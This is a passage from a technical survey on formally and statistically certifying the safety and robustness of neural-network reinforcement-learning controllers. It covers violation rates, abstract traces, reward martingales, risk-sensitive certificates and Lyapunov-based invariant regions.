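Their method splits the region as interval propagation does, but it replaces proved bounds with sampled ones. In each piece it runs the network on some random inputs and takes the smallest and largest output. They compared the bounds for one network over its whole input region, using 20 samples:

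| Method | Width of the output range |
|---|---|
| Ten million samples, taken as the true range | 0.0091 |
| Neurify, a formal tool | 11 |
| 20 samples | 0.0063 |

The formal range is about 1,200 times too wide, and the sampled range is 31% too narrow. However, the two errors have different consequences. A range that is too wide can only leave a rule unproved, while one that is too narrow can hide a violation. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli therefore offer the sampled safe rate as an indicator and not as a proof. On three ACAS Xu rules, it came within 1% of Neurify's safe rate and was 527% faster on average. Neurify needed between four and six minutes per rule. (Later tools are much stronger, so the contrast in width may be smaller today.)

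Early in training, the safe rate was high in all three tasks because the controllers hadn't learned anything useful yet and tended to keep still or stay near where they started. A robot that never moves satisfies most collision rules, so a high safe rate means little without a good task score.

As the controllers learned, the safe rate began to follow the ordinary scores. On CartPole, it followed the reward until the end of training. In navigation, it fell after many successful epochs, while the success rate stayed high. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli noticed that the controllers started to take shorter paths, closer to obstacles, around epoch 25,000. The arm behaved much like the navigation robot. An engineer who chose the latest controller for its high success rate would have got one that broke the rules over more of the region than an earlier version with similar success.

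### Equal performance, different violation rates

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) simulated part of a kidney operation in which a robotic arm grasps fatty tissue and lifts it to expose a tumour. They trained one controller with a penalty for collisions and for leaving a safe workspace, and another without it. Both exposed the tumour about equally well, scoring 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without, but the violation rate, averaged over eleven rules about the limits of the workspace, was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without.

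The average does not show how much the results vary between rules. The penalised controller had no violations on nine of the eleven rules, but it broke one rule over 24.4% of the region. The other controller broke the same rule over 91.4% of the region. This rule keeps the arm away from the spine, so it matters more than most, and in this case a report should give its result separately.

Pore and colleagues also plotted the states that the penalised controller met in 1,000 runs and found that it rarely entered the violating ones. The violation rate isn't, in general, an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule, although they describe it as one. In the running example, a machine that always starts at x = 4 never visits the violating states between 1 and 8/7, so it never breaks the rule about pushing with 0.8. A machine that always starts at x = 1.1 breaks the rule on every run, yet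 both have a violation rate of 3.6%. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli had already warned that these rates aren't probabilities.

### Locating the unsafe regions

An evaluator who knows where the violations lie can test near them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for controllers that move across a grid with obstacles. They tested 25 controllers, with about 120,000 actions each, and saw no collisions, but ProVe found violations in 0.05% to 0.09% of the region. About 1% to 2% of runs that began near those inputs ended in a collision.

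A uniform sample of 120,000 inputs would contain about 60 to 110 violations at these rates. Ordinary runs had no collisions, which suggests that they cover the region very unevenly. On a harder navigation task, the violation rates were 0.8% to 2.8%. The collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% in runs that began near the violations.

Each network had its own unsafe regions. When the other navigation controllers started near the first controller's violations, their collision rates stayed at 1% to 3%. The regions also moved during training, even between versions only 20 updates apart, so a map of one version's unsafe regions can't replace checking the next version.

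Larger networks tended to have higher violation rates. In navigation, the average rose from 1.69% with two hidden layers of 32 units to 4.59% with six layers of 256. This seems to conflict with the conjecture by Cyranka and colleagues that controllers with more parameters are more robust, but the two studies measured different things, and each average here covers only four controllers.

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) explains that an exact method for mapping all the safe regions soon becomes infeasible, because it has to solve a hard verification problem at every split. The paper instead proposes a method that accepts a region as safe based on samples, with a stated probability of error.

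*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses sampling to propose safe regions, then checks each one with Marabou, a complete verifier. If Marabou finds a counterexample, the region is reclassified as unsafe. Sampling saves time, and a mistake in it can't produce a false proof because Marabou checks every proposed region.

The resulting map shows when a shield, a separate program that replaces unsafe actions, has to run. In the study's simpler task, a shield that ran at every step changed only 5% to 11% of the actions but made the controller 31 to 40 times slower. With the map, the shield can stay off wherever the controller is proved safe. The study also found violations in all five of its best controllers for this task, none of which had collided in 100 trials. In another test without the shield, the same five had collision rates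 of 0.2% to 0.6%, low enough that 100 trials could show none.

### Correct actions and failed runs

As we saw around the tipping point, a constant and correct action can still end in a failed run. On [4, 6], where the running controller always outputs −1, a run from 4 scores 50 and a run from 6 scores 9. Checking more states doesn't reveal the failure, because the output is still −1 and still points to the centre at every state the run from 6 visits. We could even prove the rule for all x above 4 without learning anything about the failure, because the rule includes neither the growth factor of 1.2 nor the motor's limit.

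A proof about single actions shows whether the controller can fail when the rules cover every way to fail, though few real machines are simple enough for that. In the grid task, each move has a fixed result, and the evaluators could write a rule against every move into an obstacle. A violation rate of exactly zero there would mean that the controller can't collide.

For most machines, people write the rules by hand and may leave gaps. Marchesini and colleagues recorded the unsafe states their robot encountered during training and counted how many of the hand-written rules applied to each. The average was below one, so some of these states matched no rule. Other states required ruling out several actions at once.

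A rule can also cover states that may never occur. One of their rules forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close in front, and lets the ten other distance readings take any values independently. Many of those combinations may not match any real room, yet they count as much towards the violation rate as readings from a common corridor. A controller can also obey a rule and still fail. The cautious controller in the running example obeys "push towards the centre" in every state except zero, where no push is needed, but fails from 11% of its starts.

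## Bounding the return of a whole run

A proof that bounds the return has to cover every step of the closed-loop run. Adding up guarantees for single steps is not enough, because an error at one step changes the state from which the next step begins.

### How differences grow

Suppose one step of the closed loop can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L. Two runs that start a distance d apart are then at most Ld apart after one step, L²d after two and L^t d after t. If the reward changes by at most c per unit of distance, their returns over T steps differ by at most

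cd(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

For T = 100, the sum in brackets is about 138,000 when L = 1.1 and about 10 when L = 0.9. The same sum applies when a new error of size d enters the state at every step, because earlier errors can keep growing as new ones are added.

In the running example, L is 0.5 near the centre and 1.2 where the motor is at its limit. A proof that uses one constant for the whole state line has to use 1.2. It can then guarantee only that two runs starting 0.01 apart are within about 76 of each other at the last of the 50 steps, although near the centre they actually become almost identical. A useful proof therefore has to account for where the runs are.

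### Following a set of states

Abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis, replaces each number in a calculation with a simple set guaranteed to contain it. The simplest choice is a box, as in interval propagation through a network. To cover a whole run, the method carries the box through the system's motion and back into the network at every step. This produces a sequence of boxes, called an abstract trace, that contains every possible run. The trace proves that the return is at least the sum of the lower ends of the reward intervals, which is therefore a certified lower bound.

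In the earlier two-step example from Yang and colleagues, the policy copies the observed state, the reward is s + a, the next state is s + a plus noise e, and an adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5.

| Quantity | No adversary | All allowed adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| First observation and action | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| First reward | 2 | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Second state | 2 + e | [1.5, 2.5] + e |
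| Second observation and action | 2 + e | [1, 3] + e |
| Second reward | 4 + 2e | [2.5, 5.5] + 2e |
| Return | 6 + 2e | [4, 8] + 2e |

Since the noise averages to zero, the certified range for the expected return is 4 to 8. Its lower end equals the worst case worked out earlier.

The bound is exact because a lower observation lowers the action, the next state and both rewards together. If the policy were a = −s instead, the same calculation would give a return between −2 and 2, but the true range would be only −1 to 1. The boxes combine the highest second state with the highest second action, even though a higher state produces a lower action under this policy. Most feedback controllers counteract deviations in the same way, so intervals tend to be loose for them.

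### The running example

From any start in [−1, 1], with no disturbance, the running controller's action lies between −0.7 and 0.7. If we compute the next state's range from the ranges of x and u separately, its upper limit is 1.2 × 1 + 0.7 = 1.9. This limit combines x = 1 with u = 0.7, but the controller outputs −0.7 at x = 1. From the next step on, u can take any value between −1 and 1, so each new limit is 1.2 times the previous limit, plus 1.

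| Step | Limit on the size of x, treating x and u separately | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4.94 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 6.92 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 9.31 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 12.17 | 0.016 |

The limit passes 10 at step 6. The proof therefore guarantees a return of only 6, from the start and the next five steps, although every run from this region scores 50. Everett notes that some earlier methods introduced this kind of looseness by assuming that the controller could output its extreme values at every state.

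This calculation uses the exact range of u at each step, but interval propagation through the network's two hidden units loosens that range too. The limit then grows by a factor of 1.9 every step and passes 10 at step 4, so the certified return is only 4.

Splitting the region worked well for single actions but is far less effective here, because each piece's width also grows by a factor of 1.9 per step until the motor reaches its limit. If we follow each piece without splitting it again, certifying all 50 steps takes more than a trillion pieces.

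The remedy is to keep the relation between x and u. On [−1, 1] the first hidden unit is always on and the second is always off, so linear relaxation gives u = −0.7x exactly. Substituting this into the equation of motion gives x' = 0.5x, so the interval halves at every step, and one calculation certifies the full return of 50. On wider regions, where a unit can switch on or off, the bound becomes somewhat loose again.

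### A bound with a learned model

An abstract trace needs equations for the system, but reinforcement learning often treats the simulator as a black box. CAROL, the training framework of Yang and colleagues, fills this gap with a second neural network, trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state and reward. Its procedure for certifying a controller is:

1. Draw a starting state and the random numbers for one run.
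2. Widen the current box of states to include every observation that the adversary could show.
3. Pass this wider box through the controller to get a box of actions.
4. Pass the boxes of true states and actions through the learned model, and widen the result by the model's error limit.
5. Add the reward interval to the total, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run ends.
6. Record the lower end of the total. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the results.

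The procedure finds the worst case separately for each set of random numbers, as if the adversary knew them in advance. This can only lower the bound. The procedure also requires that the size of the noise not depend on the state, so that a fixed draw only shifts the box.

Yang and colleagues call the result the worst-case accumulative reward, but it averages over starting states and random events, as their robustness condition does. In the running example, with sensor errors of up to 3.5, even a perfect calculation of this measure would give the ordinary average return of 49.8, not the worst start's 26. To cover a region of starts, an evaluator can begin the trace with a box around the whole region, as in the running example, but this makes the boxes wider from the outset.

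The guarantee is probabilistic because both the sampling and the learned model can be wrong. Let R be the true expected return under the strongest allowed adversary and R̂ the result of the procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)^T] C.

The first penalty accounts for sampling error. V is the variance of the recorded lower ends, and for N = 25 and δ = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.9 standard deviations. The second penalty accounts for runs in which the model's error exceeds its limit at some step. The chance of this at any one step is δ_E. In the experiments, the limit was chosen so that δ_E was 0.1, which makes the factor in front of C 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20.

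The constant C grows with the largest possible model error and with the total, over all steps, of the sum from the start of this section. For 100 steps, this total is about 1.4 million if errors are multiplied by 1.1 at each step, and about 900 if they are multiplied by 0.9.

The proof's formula for this factor seems to give too small a value. It multiplies how strongly the controller reacts to the state by how strongly the model reacts to its inputs, which leaves out the state's direct effect on the next state. A controller that always outputs zero would make the product zero, but errors in the running example would still grow by 20% per step. The guarantee also requires the model's error limit to hold for any state and action, but the experiments estimated the limit from recorded transitions, and an adversary may push the system into states they don't cover.

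### What CAROL could certify

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL in 2023 on four simulated robots. They trained the controllers against observation errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 per coordinate, but certified them only against errors of up to 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Ordinary runs last 1,000 steps, but CAROL no longer gave a good certified bound at 20 steps on HalfCheetah or at 10 steps on Ant. These bounds are values of R̂ per step, averaged over 25 starts, and exclude the two penalties.

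Part of the looseness came from the learned model. When Yang and colleagues assumed the model was perfect, they got reasonable bounds for Walker2d over longer runs.

CAROL's controllers still had better certified bounds than those from SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, two methods that limit the effect of observation errors at single steps. CAROL's training penalty also covers only one step at a time, but it is based on the loss of certified reward and includes the effect on the system's next state. Computing it roughly doubles the time each training step takes.

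The same controllers performed much better under a simulated attack than their certificates suggest. The table gives average returns over 100 full runs. The attack used the larger training errors and was designed to change the controller's action as much as possible.

| Robot | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked | Base algorithm, no attack | Base algorithm, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,290 | 3,201 | 3,246 | 2,874 |
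| Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,774 | 3,816 | 3,617 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 3,962 | 7,706 | 2,315 |
| Ant | 5,697 | 5,362 | 4,052 | 406 |

Under attack, CAROL's Ant controller kept 94% of its return over runs 100 times as long as those on which its certificate was already weak. Loose boxes explain some of this difference, but the attack may also have been too weak, since learned adversaries had already done far more damage to another Ant controller than this kind of attack had. The true worst case lies between the certified bound and the return under attack, and on Ant these are too far apart to give a useful estimate of it.

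### Reward martingales

*Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives another kind of proof, which uses a function h instead of carrying boxes from step to step. The function gives each state a number, roughly an estimate of the reward still to come. In the paper's setting, random noise from a known distribution corrupts every observation, and a run ends when it reaches a terminal state.

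For a lower bound, h has to satisfy

r + E[h(s')] ≥ h(s)

at every non-terminal state s, where r is the reward for the step and s' is the next state. On terminal states, h has to stay between two constants, K and K'. The expected return from a start s₀ is then at least h(s₀) − K'. For an upper bound, the inequality is reversed, and the expected return is at most h(s₀) − K.

To see why, add the reward collected so far to the value of h at the current state. The lower condition means that this total never falls on average. It begins at h(s₀) and ends as the return G plus a terminal value of at most K', so

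h(s₀) ≤ E[G] + K'.

The method is named after martingales, which are quantities that stay level on average. Because the length of a run is random, the argument also needs the optional stopping theorem. The theorem applies if the expected length is finite and h changes by a bounded amount at each step.

We can check the conditions by hand in a variant of the running example. Suppose each step has reward −|x| and the run ends once |x| is at most 0.01. Near the centre, every step halves x. If h = −2|x|, the reward plus h at the next state is −|x| − 2 × 0.5|x| = −2|x|, which equals h, so both conditions hold. On terminal states, h lies between −0.02 and 0. The return from x = 1 must therefore lie between −2 and −1.98, and the actual return is −1.984. With a poorer estimate, h = −3|x|, the lower condition still holds, but we can conclude only that the return is at least −3.

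Each check involves a single step, but the result covers the whole run. The condition includes both the reward and the system's motion, unlike a rule about actions. The difficulty is finding a suitable h.

Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to serve as h. They penalise violations at the points of a grid, then check those points against a condition that is stricter by a margin. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the system, the controller and h can change. It is chosen so that if h passes at the grid points, the original condition also holds at the states in between. If the check fails, they add the counterexamples to the training data, refine the grid and try again until h passes or time runs out.

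The check replaces r with the smallest possible reward for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. This doesn't loosen the bounds in the standard CartPole task, where every step earns 1. But if rewards vary, the lower bound can't exceed the smallest reward times the expected number of steps. That bound would be loose for the pendulum benchmark, where rewards range from 0 to below −π².

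Zhi and colleagues tested the method on four small control tasks with two to four state coordinates. For each start, they compared the bounds with the average return over 200 simulated runs. In the plots for CartPole and B1, a task with two coordinates, the bounds enclosed the simulated averages. They describe the fit as tight, though it varied with the system, the controller and the noise. Training and checking took up to about three times as long for CartPole as for B1, and the grid makes the method much harder to apply to larger systems.

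They also bound the probability that the return falls far outside these limits, provided very long runs are exponentially rare. The averages of these bounds over 200 starts again enclosed the simulated frequencies.

The lower bound holds separately for each start, so its minimum over a region covers the worst start in that region. But the bound only averages over observation noise. CAROL instead averages over starts and takes the worst observation errors. To protect against an adversary, h would have to meet the lower condition for every allowed error, not just on average.

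### Certificates for risk-sensitive objectives

An evaluator may want a bound that gives more weight to bad runs than the expected return does. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, proposed a certificate for the exponential utility

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β below 0.

For β close to zero, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a wide spread lowers U. As β becomes more negative, U moves towards the lowest return. Suppose a controller scores 50 in 99% of its runs and 26 in the rest, for an average of 49.8. Then U is 49.0 at β = −0.1, 41.1 at β = −0.3 and 30.6 at β = −1.

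The certificate applies to a smoothed controller, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before it chooses an action. If an adversary shifts an observation by a small amount, the noisy observations before and after the shift have largely overlapping distributions. For a shift of size ε, the total variation distance between them is at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability of any kind of run can change by no more than this.

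Take the controller that scores 50 or 26, and suppose that those percentages already include the smoothing noise. The adversary can then raise the share of bad runs from 1% by at most the total variation distance:

| Size of the shift | Total variation distance | Certified average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 0.08 | 47.8 |
| σ | 0.38 | 40.6 |
| 2σ | 0.68 | 33.4 |
| 4σ | 0.95 | 26.9 |

Li and colleagues generalise this calculation. They consider every distribution of runs within a certain distance of the undisturbed one and find the lowest U among them. Some of these distributions are ones that no adversary could produce, so the result may be too low, but it remains a valid lower bound. They measure distance with a φ-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation. Duality then reduces the search over distributions to a search over two numbers, ξ > 0 and η:

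maximise ξ(η − E[φ*(η + ε' + exp(βG)/ξ)]).

Here ε' is the allowed distance between distributions, and φ* is a function that depends on the chosen divergence. The maximum is a lower bound on −E[exp(βG)], which converts into a lower bound on U.

The expectation is over ordinary runs of the smoothed controller, so the evaluator can estimate it by simulation without equations for the system. The evaluator uses one set of runs to choose ξ and η, and a larger second set to estimate the expectation with a 99% confidence margin. With 10,000 runs, this margin is 1.6% of the range of the averaged quantity. The bound still holds if ξ and η are poorly chosen, but it is looser.

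The disturbance is more limited than in CAROL. The adversary has a total budget for the whole run, and the derivation assumes that it shifts only the first observation. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Kumar and coauthors that reduces an adversary with such a budget to one that uses it all at the first step. A total budget is still of little use for a sensor that is wrong throughout the run. If the budget limits the combined Euclidean length of all the errors, equal errors at 100 steps can each be at most a tenth of the budget.

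Li and colleagues tested the certificate on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad), CartPole and a machine maintenance problem. The standard deviations of the smoothing noise were 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. They trained controllers with different values of β, which they could choose independently of the certificate's β. On Lunar Lander, they computed the certificate with β close to 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and with budgets between 0 and 1.

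Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, especially for larger budgets. This was true even when the certificate concerned the plain average. On Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. CartPole showed a similar pattern, and the bounds in the maintenance problem also rose at first and dropped at −0.8. Each curve belongs to one trained controller, so chance in training could explain a single drop, but it is less likely to explain the same pattern in three tasks.

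The maintenance problem suggests why some caution helps. The machine's wear runs from 0 to 10, and the operator can wait or repair it at a cost of 2. Once wear reaches 9, a repair costs 5. The best policy is to repair once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8.5 but the sensor reads 7. A controller with a threshold of 8 waits and risks the higher cost, while one with a threshold of 6 still repairs the machine. If the threshold is too low, however, the controller makes many unnecessary repairs.

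Another possible explanation is how the certificate is constructed. For a given budget and noise level, the bound depends only on the distribution of returns without an adversary, so two smoothed controllers with the same distribution get the same bound, even if an actual shift would harm one much more than the other. Risk-averse training makes low returns rarer in that distribution, which can raise the bound directly until the loss of ordinary return outweighs the gain. A higher bound is a stronger guarantee, but it doesn't show that the controller reacts less to false observations.

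The noise level also limits how large a shift the certificate can usefully cover. On Lunar Lander, a shift of 0.2 is four standard deviations of the noise, which gives a total variation distance of 0.95. For most of the tested budgets, the bound therefore cannot be much higher than the lowest possible score. More noise would extend the useful range, but the controller would then act on less accurate observations.

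## Proving that a region is safe indefinitely

Bounds computed by propagating boxes from step to step usually get looser as the run gets longer, and a bound for 50 steps doesn't cover step 51. The evaluator can avoid both problems by using a suitable function of the state and checking one condition on it, which involves a single step of the closed loop, at every state in a region. If the condition holds at all of them, no run that starts in the region ever leaves it.

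### Lyapunov functions and invariant regions

A region is invariant if every run that starts in it stays in it forever. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) points out that if an invariant region contains no unsafe state, every run that starts inside it is guaranteed to be safe. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the run converges to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright.

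A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. The condition used by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. Each step removes at least a fraction κ of V, so V shrinks towards zero and the state approaches the target.

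The sublevel set of V at level ρ contains all states with V(x) ≤ ρ. Suppose the condition holds at every state in this set. If a run starts in the set, V is no larger one step later, so the new state is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later step. The sublevel set is therefore invariant and lies inside the region of attraction.

The argument fails for regions that are not sublevel sets. For example, the system x' = −0.5x halves V = |x| at every step, but a run that starts at 3 in the region [−1, 3] moves to −1.5, which is outside the region. The sublevel set [−1, 1] is invariant.

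### The running example with pushes of up to 0.05

In the running example, we can use V = |x| and let the push w take any value with |w| ≤ 0.05 at each step. We check the controller's two regimes separately.

When |x| is at least 10/7, the disturbance adds at most 0.05 to the undisturbed size of 1.2|x| − 1:

|x'| ≤ 1.2|x| − 0.95.

The right-hand side is below |x| exactly when 0.2|x| is below 0.95, that is, when |x| is below 4.75.

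When |x| is below 10/7, the closed loop halves the state, so

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05.

This is below |x| only when |x| is above 0.1. Closer to the centre, V can rise, since a push can move the state from 0 to 0.05. A constant push of 0.05 holds the state at 0.1 forever, so runs need not converge to zero. But from any state with |x| at most 0.1, the next state also has size at most 0.1, so the pushes can't drive a run out of that region.

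Every interval [−c, c] with c between 0.1 and 4.75 is therefore invariant. Every state in the largest, [−4.75, 4.75], earns the full reward, so a run that starts there scores 50 in 50 steps and would score 1,000 in 1,000 steps. The step-by-step proof with separate ranges for x and u could guarantee a score of only 6, even for runs starting in [−1, 1].

Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a general version of this calculation. If the disturbance can add at most v to V, so that V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v, then the sublevel set at ρ is invariant when v ≤ κρ. Here v is 0.05, and the largest κ for which the inequality holds for all |x| ≤ ρ is 1/ρ − 0.2. The condition v ≤ κρ becomes 0.05 ≤ 1 − 0.2ρ, which again gives ρ ≤ 4.75.

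This limit is the tipping point found earlier for a constant outward push, 0.25 below the undisturbed limit of 5. The certificate adds a proof that a run starting within this limit stays within it under any sequence of pushes of the allowed size, constant or varying.

A certificate can again prove convergence if the disturbance shrinks near the target. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the disturbance by a function of the state and requires V to decrease for every disturbance within that bound. This requirement makes training and verification considerably harder. In the running example, if |w| were at most 5% of |x|, the central regime would give |x'| ≤ 0.55|x|, and runs would again approach zero.

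### Checking the condition with a verifier

For larger systems V is often a neural network too, and a verifier based on linear relaxation has to check the condition. Such verifiers work on boxes, whereas sublevel sets are usually curved. The tutorial therefore encloses the set in a box B and has α,β-CROWN prove that every state x in B meets at least one of two requirements:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is not in the region to be certified.
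- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B.

Without the requirement on g(x), a run could jump out of the box to states where nobody has checked V. The option V(x) ≥ ρ also matters, because V may not decrease everywhere in the box. In the undisturbed running example on the box [−6, 6], V rises at x = 5.5, so a proof of decrease over the whole box would fail. The check succeeds with ρ = 4.9 and κ = 0.004.

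The evaluator still has to find the largest level that passes, usually by bisection. With pushes of up to 0.05, suppose we know that this level is between 3 and 6. The check passes at 4.5, fails at 5.25 and 4.875, passes at 4.69 and fails at 4.78. After five checks, we know that the largest passing level is between 4.69 and 4.78.

### The two-stage method with Zubov sampling

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together for continuous-time systems. It uses a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction with a function W, which is 0 at the target, below 1 inside the region and close to 1 near its edge. One way to construct W is to add up the distance from the target over an endless run, multiply the total by a constant a, and apply the function tanh to keep the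 result between 0 and 1. In the running example without disturbances, with a = 0.1, W is 0.20 at x = 1, 0.99 at x = 4 and 1 from x = 5 outwards.

Training first fits a network V to behave like W. The method draws training states from inside the current estimate of the region and from places where V is close to 1, and it enlarges the training box to cover simulated runs that converge. Purely random sampling would mostly miss the region, which fills less than 1% of the box for the cartpole. The second stage uses a gradient search to look for states where V fails to decrease, and continues training on them.

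The certificate guarantees something slightly weaker than convergence to the target. V must decrease wherever it is between c₁ and c₂, and the motion must point inwards wherever the set where V is at most c₂ touches the edge of the box. Every run that starts in that set then reaches the smaller set where V is at most c₁ and stays there.

This method replaces bisection with a single run of α,β-CROWN. When the verifier finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. Every part of the box already proved stays proved, because the new condition applies to fewer states.

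The volumes below are averages over five training runs, except that the comparison method for the cartpole succeeded only once in five attempts.

| System | State coordinates | Region volume | Largest volume from an earlier method | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | Formal proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | 130.3 | Formal proof |
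| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | 306 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, two steering limits | 2 | 122 and 74 | 24 and 15 | Formal proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Formal proof |
| PVTOL, an aircraft in a vertical plane | 6 | 19,100 | 49.9 | Attack only |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | none | Attack only |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million | 44.5 | Attack only |
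| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | none | Simulation only |

The largest volumes have the weakest evidence. For the systems with six coordinates, a gradient attack found no state that broke the condition, but such a state may still exist. For the quadrotor, which has twelve coordinates, longer attacks often found such states, so V is not a valid certificate. The evidence for the quadrotor's region is that more than a million simulated runs from it all converged, which can bound the probability of failure but can't rule it out.

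In another experiment, Li and colleagues left out the second training stage on the cartpole. Every resulting controller passed the simulation test, but none withstood the attack or passed the formal check.

The proofs took 3 to 4 seconds for the example systems with two coordinates, compared with between two minutes and 11 hours using an older solver, dReal. The cartpole proof took 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, a 58-hour computation proved that the set where V is at most 0.2 is invariant. It checked only the thin band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001, because in continuous time a run can't leave the set without crossing that band. The proof shows that runs stay in the set, but not that they converge to the target.

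### Certified robust performance

A certificate can also limit how far the system strays while it remains in the region. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, require the sublevel set to be invariant under all allowed disturbances and model errors. They also require

V(x_K) − V(x₀) ≤ Σ (γ²|d_k|² − |e_k|²),

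where d is the disturbance, e is the deviation from the target, and the sum covers the first K steps. Since V is never negative, the total squared deviation is at most γ²Σ|d_k|² + V(x₀), up to a rescaling of V. If the reward is −|e|², this gives a certified lower bound on the return.

In the experiment, γ is 100 and the disturbance torque is at most 0.075 newton-metres, a tenth of the motor's limit. If the disturbance stays at its maximum, the formula allows an average squared deviation of about 56 per step, or a root-mean-square deviation of about 7.5 for angle and speed combined. The guarantee is therefore more useful for brief disturbances than for lasting ones.

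During adversarial training, a gradient search looks for states and disturbances that break either requirement, and the controller and V train on them. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger region. After training, bisection finds the highest level of V that α,β-CROWN can verify. An attack tests each candidate level first, so the slower verifier runs only on levels where the attack found no counterexample.

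Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method only on an inverted pendulum whose motor can exert 2% more torque than the largest torque gravity can exert. One test allowed disturbance torques, and the other required stability even when the motor's torque differed from the command by up to 25%. Their baseline was linear matrix inequalities, an older technique that replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a simple bound.

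| What the method changes | Certified area, disturbance torques | Certified area, motor error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; proof by matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Nothing; proof by α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| V only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| V and the controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

These are formal proofs, although they leave out a tiny ball around the target, where the verifier can't establish a strict inequality. They apply to a pendulum simulated in Euler steps of 0.01 seconds. Cyranka and colleagues found that changing the integration scheme can alter a pendulum's runs considerably, so a proof for a real pendulum would also have to cover the simulation error.

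The areas may also overstate which starting states are safe in practice. This controller has a memory of two numbers, and the area includes a pendulum state if the certificate covers it for at least one setting of the memory. If a controller always starts with its memory at zero, an evaluator should count only the states the certificate covers at that setting.

### What makes a certified region small

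In the table, changing only the method of proof raises the certified area from 0.16 to 8.2 for the same controller and the same V. A small certified region can therefore come from a loose proof, but also from a poor choice of V, a weak controller or the limits of the machine.

The running example separates the last three causes. With pushes of up to 0.05, no controller with this motor can guarantee holding a state beyond 4.75. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) studies this kind of limit, the largest set in which some allowed control could keep the system within its constraints forever. The cautious controller, whose push stops at 0.9, has a limit of 4.25, so the missing 0.5 on each side is due to the controller. If we keep the original controller but choose V = x for positive x and V = 2|x| for negative x, the largest certified region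 shrinks by a quarter to [−2.375, 4.75], although the controller is just as safe.

A smaller certified region is therefore not enough to rank one controller below another. Searching for failures just outside the region can help to interpret its size. If failing runs start close to the edge on all sides, a better certificate could add little. If the search finds failures only much further out, the certificate may be too conservative. For the jointly trained pendulum controller, the certified region has an area of 12.5, and the attack found no violation of the conditions up to an area of 13.1. A better proof with the same V could therefore enlarge the region by less than 5%, but another V might cover more.

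Volumes are also hard to compare between systems. A box with the volume of the twelve-coordinate quadrotor's region would have sides of about 5.7, whereas a square with the area of the strong-motor pendulum's region would have sides of about 54. Even for one system, differences in volume look dramatic in high dimensions. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the earlier one, which is a factor of about 7 in each of six directions.

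An evaluator usually receives a finished controller and can't retrain it to make the proof easier. Junnarkar and colleagues' method can keep the controller fixed and train only V. Song and colleagues focus on fixed controllers. They train an invertible network that transforms the state space, so that a box in the new coordinates is a curved region in the original ones. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that one step of the closed loop maps the box into itself. Their method found an invariant region for all 45 test systems, whereas a baseline found none. The baseline came from a method that normally adjusts the controller as well, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would perform when the controller can be changed.

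### Safe runs with low returns

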